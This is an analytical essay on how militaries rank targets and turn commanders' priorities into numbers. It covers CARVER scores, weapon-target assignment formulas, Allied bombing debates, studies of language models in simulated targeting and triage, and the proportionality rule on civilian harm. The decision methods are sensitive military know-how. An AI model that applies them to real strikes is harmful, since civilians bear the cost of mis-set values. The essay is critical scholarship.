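The vans rank first because they are easy to find, reach and destroy, although a criticality score of 2 means that losing them would have no significant effect on the headquarters. Adding the scores lets ease of attack make up for low value. An expected-utility calculation multiplies a target's value by the chance of success, so a nearly worthless target stays near the bottom however easy it is to attack. If the generator is worth 100 points and the raid has a 0.4 chance of destroying it, the expected gain is 40, compared with 1.9 for vans worth 2 points with a 0.95 chance of being destroyed.

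The total also partly counts the same thing twice, since the manual describes effect as closely related to criticality. The steps on the scales are uneven too. A halt within a day scores 7 or 8 for criticality and a halt within a week scores 5 or 6, but nothing shows that this two-point difference matters as much as a two-point difference in how easily a target can be recognised.

A sensible officer would cross out the vans, and the manual does limit the choice to targets that fit the commander's intent. CARVER is more useful as a checklist than as a score, because it makes a team ask the same six questions about every target and write down the answers. The manual says that an officer who follows this process "can comfortably defend his choices", but that confidence may be misplaced if the six scores behind the total are rough guesses.

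### A bridge and a depot

Weights show how much each criterion matters to the planners. Suppose they score a bridge and a depot on the immediate effect on the adversary and the time the adversary would need to restore what it lost. A higher score means a larger effect or a longer time to restore. The bridge scores 8 for effect but 3 for time to restore, because engineers could soon put up a temporary crossing. The depot scores 5 for effect and 7 for time to restore.

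If the enemy is about to attack the town, the immediate effect matters most, and the commander might give it a weight of 0.7 and restoration time a weight of 0.3. If the siege is likely to last for months, the commander might reduce the weight of the immediate effect to 0.4 and increase that of restoration time to 0.6.

| | Bridge | Depot | First on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights 0.7 and 0.3** | 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5 | 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 7 = 5.6 | Bridge |
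| **Weights 0.4 and 0.6** | 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.0 | 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 7 = 6.2 | Depot |

Two planners could agree on all four scores and still rank the targets in opposite orders if they weight them differently. If w is the weight on immediate effect, the bridge's total is 8w + 3(1 − w) and the depot's is 5w + 7(1 − w). The totals are equal when w is 4/7, or about 0.57. The bridge ranks first at any higher w, so planners who disagree over whether w is 0.6 or 0.7 don't need to resolve that to rank these two targets.

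As with the launcher, a new forecast can change the order even if the priorities stay the same. If the river floods during a long siege and nobody can build a temporary crossing for weeks, the bridge's score for restoration time might rise from 3 to 6. Its total would then be 3.2 + 3.6 = 6.8, which would move it ahead of the depot.

### Value depends on the other targets

A target's value also depends on what else the force destroys. Suppose the enemy needs to bring 300 tonnes of supplies a day across a river with two bridges, each of which can carry 400 tonnes a day. Destroying one bridge only forces a detour, because the other can carry all the supplies. Once one bridge is down, destroying the other stops the supplies completely.

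A list that scores targets one at a time can't show that destroying one of two bridges achieves little unless the other is destroyed too. If each bridge gets half of the pair's value, both may rank near the middle of the list, with the cutoff between them. The force then attacks only one bridge and gains almost nothing. If each attack has a 0.8 chance of success and they fail independently, the chance of destroying both bridges is only 0.64. Planners should compare that chance of gaining the pair's full value with what the same aircraft could do elsewhere.

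Destroying one target can also make another less valuable. Suppose a launcher can't fire without its radar, and no other radar is available. Destroying either one protects tonight's supply flights, so after one is gone, the other is worth much less. If planners score each at 100 points, attacking both would appear to gain 200, but the real gain might be 110.

The Joint Chiefs warn that removing one seemingly isolated target may make an entire list ineffective. If a political leader removes one of the two bridges from the list to avoid harming people nearby, attacking the other may become pointless.

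In another example, from the US Army's CARVER manual, railway bridges may matter less as targets when the enemy has few locomotives, because the shortage already limits its trains. If the attackers' own army will need the bridges, it may be better to guard them. As a campaign succeeds, the values planners first gave to targets can therefore become wrong.

### Ball bearings, oil or railways

During the Second World War, Allied planners disagreed about which part of the German war economy to bomb. In March 1943 the Committee of Operations Analysts, a group of officers and civilians who advised the U.S. Army Air Forces, ranked ball bearings near the top of its target list, behind fighter aircraft and ahead of oil. Aircraft, tanks and machine tools all needed bearings, and factories around a single town, Schweinfurt, made about half of Germany's supply.

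Arthur Harris, head of the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command, dismissed such proposals as "panaceas". He doubted that the loss of any one product would cripple Germany and preferred to bomb whole cities.

American bombers attacked Schweinfurt in August and October 1943. After the war, the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey examined German factories and records. According to its *Summary Report* on the European war (1945), bearing output at Schweinfurt in September 1943 fell to 35% of its earlier level. But the Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers in the October raid and did not attack the town again for four months. Germany used its stocks, redesigned equipment to take other kinds of bearings, and moved production elsewhere. The Survey found no evidence that the attacks had any measurable effect on essential war production.

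The analysts were right that German industry could not do without bearings, but they underestimated its stocks, its ability to use substitutes and how long it would be before bombers could return. Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, later claimed that repeated attacks on all the bearing factories would have stopped arms production within about four months. If he was right, the factories were a good target only for an air force that could keep attacking them, which the Allies could not do in 1943.

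In early 1944, Allied planners disagreed about how heavy bombers could best support the invasion of France. Solly Zuckerman, a zoologist who advised Eisenhower's deputy, Arthur Tedder, wanted to bomb railway yards and repair shops in France and Belgium. He had studied the bombing of railways in Sicily and southern Italy and concluded that attacks on a few major centres had paralysed the network.

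Carl Spaatz, who commanded the American strategic bombers in Europe, wanted to attack oil production instead. Much of his case came from the Enemy Objectives Unit, a group of American economists in London. One of them, Walt Rostow, later gave their account in *Pre-Invasion Bombing Strategy* (1981). The economists argued that the German army needed only a small part of French railway capacity and could take it from civilian traffic. They also thought repair crews would quickly reopen a bombed yard. If the Allies wanted to cut the railways, the economists preferred that they bomb bridges.

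Eisenhower chose the railway plan after a meeting on 25 March 1944. Supporters of the oil plan could not promise that it would affect the fighting in the first weeks after the landings, because German forces in the west had fuel in reserve. Eisenhower could therefore have accepted Spaatz's claims about oil and still ranked railways first, since a failed landing would have been a disaster. Spaatz put more weight on the war as a whole. This part of their disagreement resembles the choice of weights for the bridge and the depot.

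Much of the rest was about predictions, some of which the Allies could test. Planners had estimated that cutting a bridge over the Seine might take about 1,200 tons of bombs. On 7 May eight fighter-bombers, each carrying two 1,000-pound bombs, destroyed the railway bridge at Vernon with about 8 tons. Other bridges generally took more, but far less than the estimate. The result strengthened the case for attacking bridges without anyone changing their view of what the invasion was for.

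Larger-scale results were harder to interpret. French railway traffic fell from 69% of its early-1944 level in mid-May to 38% by 9 June. By then Allied aircraft were attacking yards, bridges and moving trains, so supporters of each method could credit it with the decline.

Spaatz got his attacks on oil too, starting in May 1944. The Survey reported that aviation fuel output from Germany's synthetic plants fell from 175,000 tons in April to 30,000 in July and 5,000 in September. It also found that bombing railways inside Germany, which intensified that September, did enormous damage to the economy. Weekly wagon loadings fell from about 900,000 in August to 214,000 in early March 1945. Some of that decline would have happened anyway, because Germany was losing territory.

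A separate British survey gave more credit to the attacks on transport, but Zuckerman had a leading part in that work, so it is not an independent check on his advice. The attacks on oil and railways also overlapped, so nobody could observe what either would have achieved alone. The American survey also concluded that attacks on power stations would have seriously affected war production. The Allies had never made electricity a primary target, so even the best-informed planners of the time may have ranked a very valuable target far too low.

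These experts had much the same information about Germany but ranked targets differently. Better analysis could have narrowed their disagreements over stocks, repair times and the number of bombs needed to destroy a bridge. Eisenhower would still have had to decide how much to risk in Normandy for the sake of a faster German collapse later, and how many French civilian deaths to accept for the railway plan.

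### Ranking people by their connections

Voke's *Artificial Intelligence for Command and Control of Air Power* (2019) listed target prioritisation among the jobs in which AI could help air commanders. Social network analysis, a long-standing method, ranks people by their links to others. The Field Artillery Association's *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology* describes planners using it alongside CARVER to find high-value targets, then using the mission's objectives to pick out the high-payoff ones.

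An analyst can build a network from call records by making each phone a point and linking phones that have called each other. The simplest measure of a point's importance is degree centrality, the number of links it has. Another is betweenness centrality, how often the point lies on the shortest path between two others. A person with high betweenness may be a go-between whose loss would split the network.

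People with many contacts can easily rank high on these measures without being important. Suppose an armed group's leader phones only two deputies, and each deputy phones ten fighters. A cook phones both deputies and all 20 fighters about meals. The leader has 2 links, each deputy has 12 and the cook has 22. The cook also lies on the shortest path between any two fighters who have different deputies. The cook therefore ranks first on both measures. A leader who sends all messages by courier, as Osama bin Laden did in his last years, would not appear in the call records.

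In *Mapping Networks of Terrorist Cells* (2002), the consultant Valdis Krebs used news reports to map the links among the 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001 and their associates. Mohamed Atta was the most central person on the map, which matched what investigators had already established about his role as ringleader. This is only one case, and Krebs drew the map after the attack, when journalists were looking for Atta's contacts. Krebs also warned that a few missing people or links can greatly change centrality scores.

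The US National Security Agency tested SKYNET, the program that gave a well-known journalist a high score, by checking whether it could pick out a handful of known couriers from a very large number of phone users. Success would show that the program recognised people who behaved like couriers, but not how much the loss of any of them would hurt al-Qaeda or how soon someone else would take over the job.

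### Language models that set priorities

Language models can use a written account of the commander's aim, which a centrality score leaves out. In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025) had a model assign interceptors to incoming threats in a simulation. The model used the positions and timing of the interceptors, threats and defended places, and could revise its assignments as the situation changed. Autenrieb and Ostermann report better consistency, adaptability and priorities for the mission as a whole.

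The standard here is performance in a simulated defence, which suits the task fairly well because the purpose is clear and a simulation can show which threats get through. But someone has already decided which places to defend, so the result is weak evidence of whether a model could choose between a bridge and a depot in a campaign whose aims are in dispute.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) applies a legal and moral standard to the targets that several publicly available models chose in simulated conflicts. The measures included how often a model chose dual-use targets, which serve both civilian and military purposes, and how much danger to civilians it accepted. All the models regularly chose dual-use targets in every region tested, and overall they also tended to choose civilian ones. The choice of model predicted the risk better than any other factor, while differences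 between regions were rarely significant.

An attack on a dual-use target such as a bridge may be lawful, so a high rate is a warning sign rather than a count of violations. The test also does not measure military value, so a model that chose only remote and useless targets would get an excellent score. But the large differences between models matter for ranking, because an armed force that switches models may change its priorities without any commander deciding to.

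Speed is another common standard. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer, calls time the most compelling measure of how well AI works in targeting. He suggests that game theory, decision trees and a statistical method called logistic regression could help set priorities. He also describes a study in the *Naval Engineers Journal* that rejected some other methods because their results could not be explained. Commanders must legally justify an attack, so an unexplained ranking is a serious problem for them. A fast ranking can still be wrong, and so can a clearly explained one, as the CARVER total for the vans shows.

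Crifasi also argues that general-purpose language models do not understand military terms. For example, to "destroy" a target means to stop it from performing its main function for the rest of the mission, which may require more than physical damage. A model that ignored the time requirement would rank a bridge too highly if engineers could replace it in days. Crifasi does not report a test of this claim. The problem looks fairly easy to reduce, since developers can include the Army's definitions in a model's instructions and check whether its rankings change accordingly.

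Researchers could test a model by changing the situation and checking whether its ranking changes correctly. If the siege is going to last for months instead of days, the depot should move up the list. If one of the two bridges has already fallen, the other should move up. Presenting the same targets in a different order should not change the ranking. This test needs no agreed ranking, whereas the result of comparing the model's list with an experienced planner's would depend on the planner. A model that agreed with Spaatz in 1944 would have disagreed with Zuckerman. The test would also reveal a model that gives plausible reasons for a list that has little to do with the commander's aim.

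## Giving a commander's priorities to a machine as numbers

A ranked list may be enough for people dividing up an air force's work, but software that recommends which target to attack needs numerical target values. Data on weapons and enemy positions do not contain those values, so someone has to supply them or a rule for calculating them.

### Matching weapons to targets

The weapon-target assignment problem is to allot weapons to targets so that the least total target value survives. Let V_j be the value of target j and p_ij the chance that weapon i destroys it. Let x_ij be 1 if weapon i goes to target j and 0 if it doesn't. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, write the quantity to minimise as

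Σ_j V_j × Π_i (1 − p_ij)^(x_ij).

If the weapons succeed or fail independently, the product is the chance that target j survives every weapon sent against it. Multiplying it by V_j gives the target's expected surviving value, and the sum adds this over all targets. The kill probabilities are predictions. The target values come from outside the formula, and the calculation can't show that they are wrong.

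Suppose there are three identical weapons, and each has a 0.5 chance of destroying whichever of two targets it is fired at. The first target is worth 10 points and the second is worth v. The table gives the expected value that survives under each way of dividing the weapons between the targets.

| Weapons on first and second target | Surviving value | If v = 4 | If v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 1.25 + v | 5.25 | **3.25** |
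| 2 and 1 | 2.5 + 0.5v | **4.5** | 3.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 5 + 0.25v | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0 and 3 | 10 + 0.125v | 10.5 | 10.25 |

If the second target is worth 4, the best plan sends two weapons to the first target and one to the second. If it is worth 2, all three should go to the first. After two weapons, the first target has 2.5 points of expected value left, and a third weapon would remove half of that. The same weapon would remove half of the second target's value, v, so the best plan changes when v passes 2.5.

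With 20 weapons and 20 targets there are about 10²⁶ possible allotments, and the benefit of each weapon depends on where the others go. Programs for large problems therefore either use rules of thumb or rewrite the problem to examine only promising combinations. One rule of thumb is to make the most valuable single pairing first, then the next. This gives the best answer when all the weapons are identical, but it can fail when they differ. Suppose two targets are worth 10 points each. Weapon A has a 0.9 chance against the first and 0.8 against the second, while weapon B has a 0.8 chance against the first and cannot reach the second. Under the rule, A goes to the first target, so B has to go there too, and the expected gain is 9.8 points. Sending A to the second target and B to the first would gain an expected 16 points.

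*Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) describes exact methods as suited to small or simplified cases and rules of thumb as dominant in larger ones, but this is changing. Pytlak and colleagues report that the original formula takes at least several tens of minutes to solve for 200 weapons and 200 targets, but that recent methods can handle more than 10,000 of each. Computing power is therefore less of an obstacle than it was, but target values are still just as hard to obtain.

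The basic problem also requires every weapon to be fired, because it gives no value to a weapon kept for later. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) adds a second aim, which is to keep the cost of the weapons low. This produces a set of plans, each doing the most damage possible for its cost. In the example with v = 4, the least value that can survive is 14 points if the force fires nothing, 9 if it fires one weapon, 6.5 with two and 4.5 with all three. Software can calculate that firing the third weapon gains 2 points, but someone still has to judge whether keeping it for later would be worth more.

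If a force can see the result of each shot before it fires the next, its software needs only the commander's ranking of the two targets, not their values. The best plan, whether v is 4 or 2, is to fire at the more valuable target until it is destroyed, then at the other. Every shot has the same chance of success, so the first hit should be on the more valuable target. With v = 4, this plan cuts the expected surviving value from 4.5 to 3.25. If the kill probabilities differed, the software would need the values again.

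There is often little time to revise the values. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes one attempt to speed up the process. If options appear that fast, most of the values will have to be in the software before the targets are found.

### Asking the commander

Commanders can most simply state their priorities as an order of importance. The US Air Force's *USAF Intelligence Targeting Guide* (1998) calls this an ordinal scale and treats it as one of the easiest methods. But an order is not enough in the example with three weapons fired together, where planners need to know whether the first target is worth more than four times as much as the second.

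Planners can ask for scores instead. *Close Combat Missile Methodology Study*, which compared mixes of short-range missiles, took its weights from interviews with experts, using the Simple Multi-Attribute Rating Technique. In the usual version, an expert gives the least important characteristic 10 points and scores the others relative to it. Scores of 10 and 30 then become weights of 0.25 and 0.75.

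DeWees and colleagues imagine a commander who gives 1,000 points to destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and −500 to losing a fighter jet. They check these scores by finding two outcomes with the same total. Destroying one carrier without losing a fighter totals 1,000 points, as does destroying two carriers and losing two fighters. The commander should therefore be indifferent between them. If she strongly prefers one, the scores do not reflect her values, and software that used them would make choices she would reject.

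Her preference also shows which way to adjust the scores. Suppose she would prefer destroying both carriers until destroying the second meant losing five fighters. One carrier is then worth five fighters, so the score for losing a fighter should be −200. But the indifference test may not show why the scores are wrong. If the enemy has only two carriers, sinking the second might end its naval campaign, which would make the second worth more than the first. A fixed score per carrier would then be wrong whatever the score for a fighter.

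Another test uses probabilities to put very different targets on one scale. Planners ask the commander to choose between destroying a missile launcher for certain and a mission that might destroy a carrier but would otherwise achieve nothing. They vary the mission's chance of success until she has no preference. If that happens at 20% and the carrier is worth 1,000 points, the launcher is worth 0.2 × 1,000, or 200 points.

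But people's answers to such questions can depend on the wording. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 people. When the safe option was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same average result. When the same option was described as 400 people dying, only 22% chose it. DeWees and colleagues want officers to learn about such effects and developers to help commanders refine their values by showing them realistic hypothetical choices. Developers could also ask each question both ways, because a commander who gives conflicting answers may not have a settled value for the software to use.

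All these methods collect values before the software has produced any plans. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) contrasts them with methods that produce the plans first and let a person choose among the best. Many commanders would probably find it easier to choose between two specific plans than to say how many fighters a carrier is worth. But a person then has to choose every time, which is too slow if the software is supposed to act at machine speed. Automated tests that simulate command have nobody present to choose, and the paper describes setting the weights in such tests as a largely open problem.

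### Learning from past choices

Software can also infer values from a commander's past choices. For example, the pilot's close attack, at a 10% risk to her aircraft, implied that the launcher was worth at least 133 points. If she attacked from a distance on another day, when the risk was 14% and nothing else had changed, that would imply a value of at most 200. More choices of this kind would narrow the range.

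The inference depends on what she believed, though. If she thought the risk on the first day was only 5%, her choice implied a value of at least 50, not 133. An analyst cannot tell from a record of choices alone whether someone assigned a high value or made an optimistic forecast.

DARPA (2022) announced In the Moment, a programme to match algorithms to trusted human decision-makers where there is no agreed right answer. It noted that two experienced military leaders facing the same situation might make different tactical decisions. The first phase dealt with medical triage (deciding whom to treat first), so its results are only indirect evidence about attack decisions.

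*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) introduced a set of triage scenarios in which each possible choice is labeled as reflecting a high or low level of some attribute, such as risk aversion. In a similar scenario in *ALIGN* (2025), a thief and a person who tried to stop the theft are both hurt, the thief more seriously. The language model normally chooses to treat the thief first, but it chooses the other person when instructed to strongly emphasize moral desert.

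*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to score each option from 0 to 1 on each attribute, and a formula to pick the option whose scores are closest to a person's profile. Suppose a medic's profile is 0.8 for favouring patients who did not cause the emergency and 0.2 for favouring their own unit. An option that scores 0.9 and 0.3 is 0.14 away from the profile, and one that scores 0.3 and 0.1 is 0.51 away, so the formula picks the first. People can inspect the scores to see why it was picked.

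However, closeness is an odd way to measure value. If a medic's profile is 0.7 for saving as many lives as possible, the formula ranks an option that scores 0.7 above one that scores 1.0, even if they are otherwise the same. The medic may have scored 0.7 only because other concerns sometimes came first, and would still rather save more people.

*DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes the aim of developing an alignment score, a measure of how closely software matches a person's attributes, as a basis for appropriate trust. Researchers have therefore tested whether people trust software more when its choices resemble their own. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) first represented each attribute of a person as a single number, but even software designed to match that number perfectly typically scored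 only 0.3 to 0.5 out of 1 for alignment. They switched to curves showing how a person's choices varied from case to case, but alignment did not significantly predict trust in an experiment with 32 medics and other clinicians. The experiment used about 12 questions per attribute, although preliminary work suggested that an accurate profile needed 30 to 50.

In a later experiment, alignment on the priority people gave to saving the most lives predicted trust and willingness to delegate. Alignment on the priority they gave to patients' later quality of life predicted them only after Cohn and colleagues rescored the answers by a new method. Trying a second method after the first has failed makes a chance finding more likely, so the quality-of-life result needs to be tested in a new experiment.

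In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report stronger results from 64 military medical staff. When the staff had to choose between software matched to them and an unadjusted version, they chose the matched software 85% of the time. But the correlation between alignment and trust was only about 0.22, so alignment explained roughly 5% of the variation in trust.

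The 85% figure is also easy to misread, because Kitware, one of the developers, describes it in two ways. According to its *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the second phase aimed to raise the preference for matched over baseline software from 60% to 85%. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the same goal as raising the share of human decisions delegated to AI, which would be a much bigger achievement because a medic who prefers one program to another may not want either to decide.

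British government scientists ran similar trials with military medics in October 2025, and told the medics only afterwards that they had been judging AI. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, gives no results.

### How the numbers go wrong

People may trust software that resembles them even when their own choices are poor. One attribute in McVay and colleagues' experiment was how far medics favoured patients from their own unit. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide who is treated first. A medic who treats lightly wounded comrades before badly wounded enemies violates that rule, and software that copied the medic would violate it consistently. Similarly, if an officer has always attacked bridges first because they are easy to find, target-selection software that learns from those attacks may give bridges a high value.

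Values may also come from a developer without anyone noticing. A program may give every target the same value until someone changes it, and Adams and colleagues' basic formula gives every attribute the same weight. Language models also have default preferences, so Adams and colleagues tested models without a profile as well. The ICRC warns that software for more complex planning contains more assumptions, which are harder to show to users or check.

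Even values that a commander chose carefully can become outdated. Suppose the second target in the three-weapon example was worth 2 points when the commander scored it but is worth 4 by the time of the attack. The software still sends all three weapons to the first target, which leaves an expected 5.25 points of target value intact. The best plan would leave 4.5, so the outdated score leaves 0.75 points more than necessary, even though every kill probability is correct. Developers could give each score an expiry time, after which the software would require a new one.

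Another common worry is false precision, since a commander who gives a target 260 points probably could not defend that figure against 240. But small errors usually do little harm. In the three-weapon example, sending two weapons to the first target and one to the second is the best plan for any v from 2.5 to 10. If v is 2.6, that plan leaves 3.8 points, while sending all three weapons to the first target leaves 3.85. A commander who wrongly scored the second target at 2.4 would therefore lose only 0.05 points. The greater danger is that the software shows only the winning plan. A commander who could see that two plans were nearly equal might choose between them for a reason that the scores left out.

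Some commanders will refuse to put a number on certain things. Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied such refusals in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000). Participants approved when a hospital administrator chose to save a child's life instead of the hospital's money, but they thought worse of him if he had taken a long time to decide. An officer who puts a number on something sacred may expect the same reaction. Cohn and colleagues included "sacred values" among the attributes in a small internal test, but measuring how strongly someone holds such a value does not settle how software should use it.

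Developers could represent a commander's refusal to destroy a hospital as a huge penalty, such as 1,000,000 points. But an expected-utility sum multiplies the penalty by its probability, so a 0.01% chance of destroying the hospital would subtract only 100 points, and a big enough gain could outweigh it. An infinite penalty would rule out any attack with the slightest chance of destroying the hospital, which might mean every attack nearby. Developers could instead reject any plan in which that chance is above a fixed limit, such as 0.1%. This keeps the hospital out of the sum, but someone has to choose the limit, and a stricter one rules out more attacks. Putting numbers on civilian lives raises the same difficulty, along with legal ones.

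*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* describes a design in which software stores people's values, makes the ordinary decisions and passes moral dilemmas to people. People can change this division at any time. Commanders would then not have to assign a number to everything in advance. But the software has to detect a dilemma before passing it on, and it may miss one that involves something its stored values don't cover.

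### Trade-offs that nobody wrote down

Commanders make trade-offs whether or not they write them down. DeWees and colleagues argue that if commanders will not state them, either machines cannot help or the trade-offs will be hidden in the machines' own value models. Stated values can at least be compared and challenged. Suppose one squadron accepts attacks that lose an average of 0.6 aircraft for each extra launcher destroyed, while another turns down attacks that would lose 0.2. If an aircraft is worth 500 points, the first squadron treats a launcher as worth at least 300 points and the second treats it as worth at most 100. The air force could destroy more launchers for the same losses if the first squadron took fewer risks and the second took more, but it is unlikely to notice this unless someone works out the implied values. This is a good reason to record values, but a weaker reason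 to let software act on them alone, because recorded values can become outdated.

Software can still be useful when its values do not exactly match the commander's. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that the case for delegating a decision depends on how well the software's values match, how accurate its beliefs are, and which actions it can take. Suppose the launcher is worth 200 points to the commander, and she thinks a close attack carries a 10% risk to the aircraft when the true risk is 20%. She orders the close attack, which at the true risk is worth 160 − 100 = 60 points. Software that values the launcher at only 150 but uses the true risk would choose the distant attack, which is worth 90 points by her values. The paper finds that delegating every kind of problem to software would require almost perfectly matched values and complete trust in the software's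 beliefs.

Software could also require less input from commanders. In the three-weapon example, it could first calculate that the plan changes when v is 2.5, then prompt the commander to say whether the second target is worth more than a quarter of the first. This is easier than giving two scores, and the commander can answer with the current situation in mind. With hundreds of targets there would be too many such questions, so the software would have to limit them to those whose answers would make a large difference to the plan.

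## Weighing civilian harm against military advantage

The values a commander assigns to targets do not account for harm to the people who live nearby. Software could treat that harm as one more score to trade off, but the law of war has its own rule for weighing it against military advantage, and that rule does not set how much harm a given advantage can justify.

### The proportionality rule

The proportionality rule appears in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. It forbids an attack if the civilian deaths, injuries and damage that the attackers expect "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts proportionality as customary law.

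Attackers have to apply the rule to what they can reasonably expect beforehand. An attack may therefore violate the rule even if it kills nobody, or comply despite killing many people if the attackers had good reason to expect few deaths. Broude and Levy (2019) note in *Outcome Bias and Expertise* that investigators may consider only the information available at the time of the attack. Ignoring the outcome can be hard for an investigator who knows that 20 people died, so it would help to keep a copy of the forecast the commander saw.

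Suppose analysts predict that the close attack would kill an average of three civilians in an apartment block near the launcher. The military advantage is also partly a prediction. The attack has a 0.8 chance of destroying the launcher, and destroying it would raise the chance of relieving the town from 0.5 to 0.7, so the attack raises that chance by an average of 16 percentage points. How much relieving the town matters is a valuation. Someone must then judge whether three expected deaths are excessive for a 16-point better chance of relief, which is also a valuation and can't be settled with data on weapons or the enemy.

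People can still disagree about how to weigh a prediction. An average of three deaths could mean that three people will almost certainly die, or that there is a 3% chance of an explosion that kills 100, and the treaty has no formula for comparing the two. The military advantage also depends on how much of an operation one counts. When Britain and Germany ratified the treaty, they declared that they would consider the advantage of an attack as a whole, not of its isolated parts. Destroying both of the enemy's two supply bridges stops the supplies, but destroying only one gains almost nothing, so almost any civilian death would be excessive if that strike were judged alone.

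### Reducing the harm first

The treaty also requires attackers to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, and they must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as possible. They must warn civilians if circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm would be excessive. Proportionality then applies to the remaining harm.

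Suppose an attack on the launcher would kill an average of three civilians at night but one by day, with the same chance of success. If waiting for daylight was feasible, attacking at night would be unlawful even if three deaths were not excessive.

Software is much better suited to this comparison than to judging proportionality. If two attacks offer the same advantage, nobody has to decide how many lives the launcher is worth. A program can compare a hundred combinations of time, direction and fuse, and identify which would harm the fewest people. A value judgment is still needed when the option that is safer for civilians has a drawback. For example, if attacking by day raised the risk to the crew from 2% to 10%, someone would have to judge whether a daytime attack was still feasible.

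### How much a machine may contribute

Commenting on Holland Michel's report, the ICRC says that people must make legal determinations, including whether the expected harm is excessive. They and their commanders are responsible for these decisions and cannot transfer that responsibility to a program. They may use computed estimates to inform their judgement, and the law requires them to assess information from all available sources. But a commander who relied only on one system's output to conclude that an object was a lawful target would probably not meet that requirement.

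The ICRC therefore wants users to be able to understand a system's output, challenge it and check it against another source. It also wants them to have time to deliberate, and points out that slowing down is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties.

Because this position rests on responsibility, it would hold even if software became more accurate than people. It fits the division of work that DeWees and colleagues propose, but it is hard to reconcile with their idea that commanders could set values in advance. A commander who decides beforehand that a launcher is worth up to three civilian deaths has judged a whole category of attacks, but the rule applies to each attack, based on the facts at the time.

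Some lawyers would accept such limits. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) that machines were unlikely to assess military advantage by themselves in the near future, but that people could program a cautious ceiling on civilian harm for each type of target and adjust it as the campaign changed. The ceiling has to be cautious because it may become outdated. If it is below what the commander would accept even when the target matters least, an outdated figure can only prevent the machine from making attacks that the commander would have allowed. A ceiling of zero is safest, but the machine would still depend on the casualty forecast.

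Other lawyers think numbers distort the judgement. *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation* argues that AI is making targeting law more mechanical and seemingly more objective, although many of its elements are relatively indeterminate. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that civilians will be less protected if states substitute probabilities for legal assessment.

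Some kinds of harm are easier to count than others. A casualty estimate for an attack on a bridge may be zero even though the bridge carries a water main whose loss could make people ill weeks later. This is a good reason not to rely on a casualty figure alone, but a commander with no figures could overlook the water main just as easily. A written list of the other expected harms, shown beside the estimate, would solve much of this problem.

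### Casualty thresholds

For decades, armed forces have used casualty thresholds, which American forces called non-combatant casualty cut-off values, to decide who must approve an attack. If the forecast civilian toll exceeds the threshold, someone more senior must approve the attack. For example, a colonel might approve attacks expected to kill no civilians, a general those expected to kill up to five, and the defence minister any above that.

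During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed approval from Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, for any air attack likely to kill more than 30 civilians. In July 2003, the New York Times reported that commanders had proposed more than 50 such attacks and that Rumsfeld had approved them all. The requirement may still have discouraged commanders from proposing others.

A threshold is an administrative rule and cannot replace the legal test, because it does not include military advantage. An attack expected to kill one civilian may be excessive if it would destroy only an empty lorry, while one expected to kill 40 may be lawful if it would stop a missile aimed at a crowded city. A commander can raise the threshold by order, as reportedly happened in Gaza in October 2023, but that does not make any attack more lawful. Thresholds also usually apply to each attack separately.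 If the limit is ten civilian deaths, two attacks expected to kill six civilians each need no higher approval, but a single attack expected to kill 12 does.

Thresholds can still protect people by adding time and a second opinion. Suppose half of all officers would approve a particular attack. If two officers chosen at random must both approve it independently, the chance of it going ahead falls from 50% to 25%. The real effect is probably smaller, because the senior officer knows that a subordinate already supports the attack.

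Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, discusses making thresholds part of the law. He and Yuval Shany, another Israeli legal scholar, worry that software will greatly increase the number of lawful attacks. In his example, people might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day. If each attack were expected to kill two civilians, attacking every target would kill 200 civilians a year without the AI system and 36,500 with it, even though each attack might be proportionate. One remedy would be to presume that an attack planned with decision support is illegal if the civilian harm exceeds a fixed limit.

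Shereshevsky acknowledges that the defending side might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians. The proposal would also give armed forces a reason to avoid decision support even when it identified targets better than people did. Existing law may solve part of the problem. Once the launcher's only radar is gone, far fewer civilian deaths would be proportionate in an attack on the launcher, but software that still used the launcher's old value would not reflect this.

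### Asking experts for a number

*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that tested how consistently people apply the rule. *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) is an earlier report of the same experiment. The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public.

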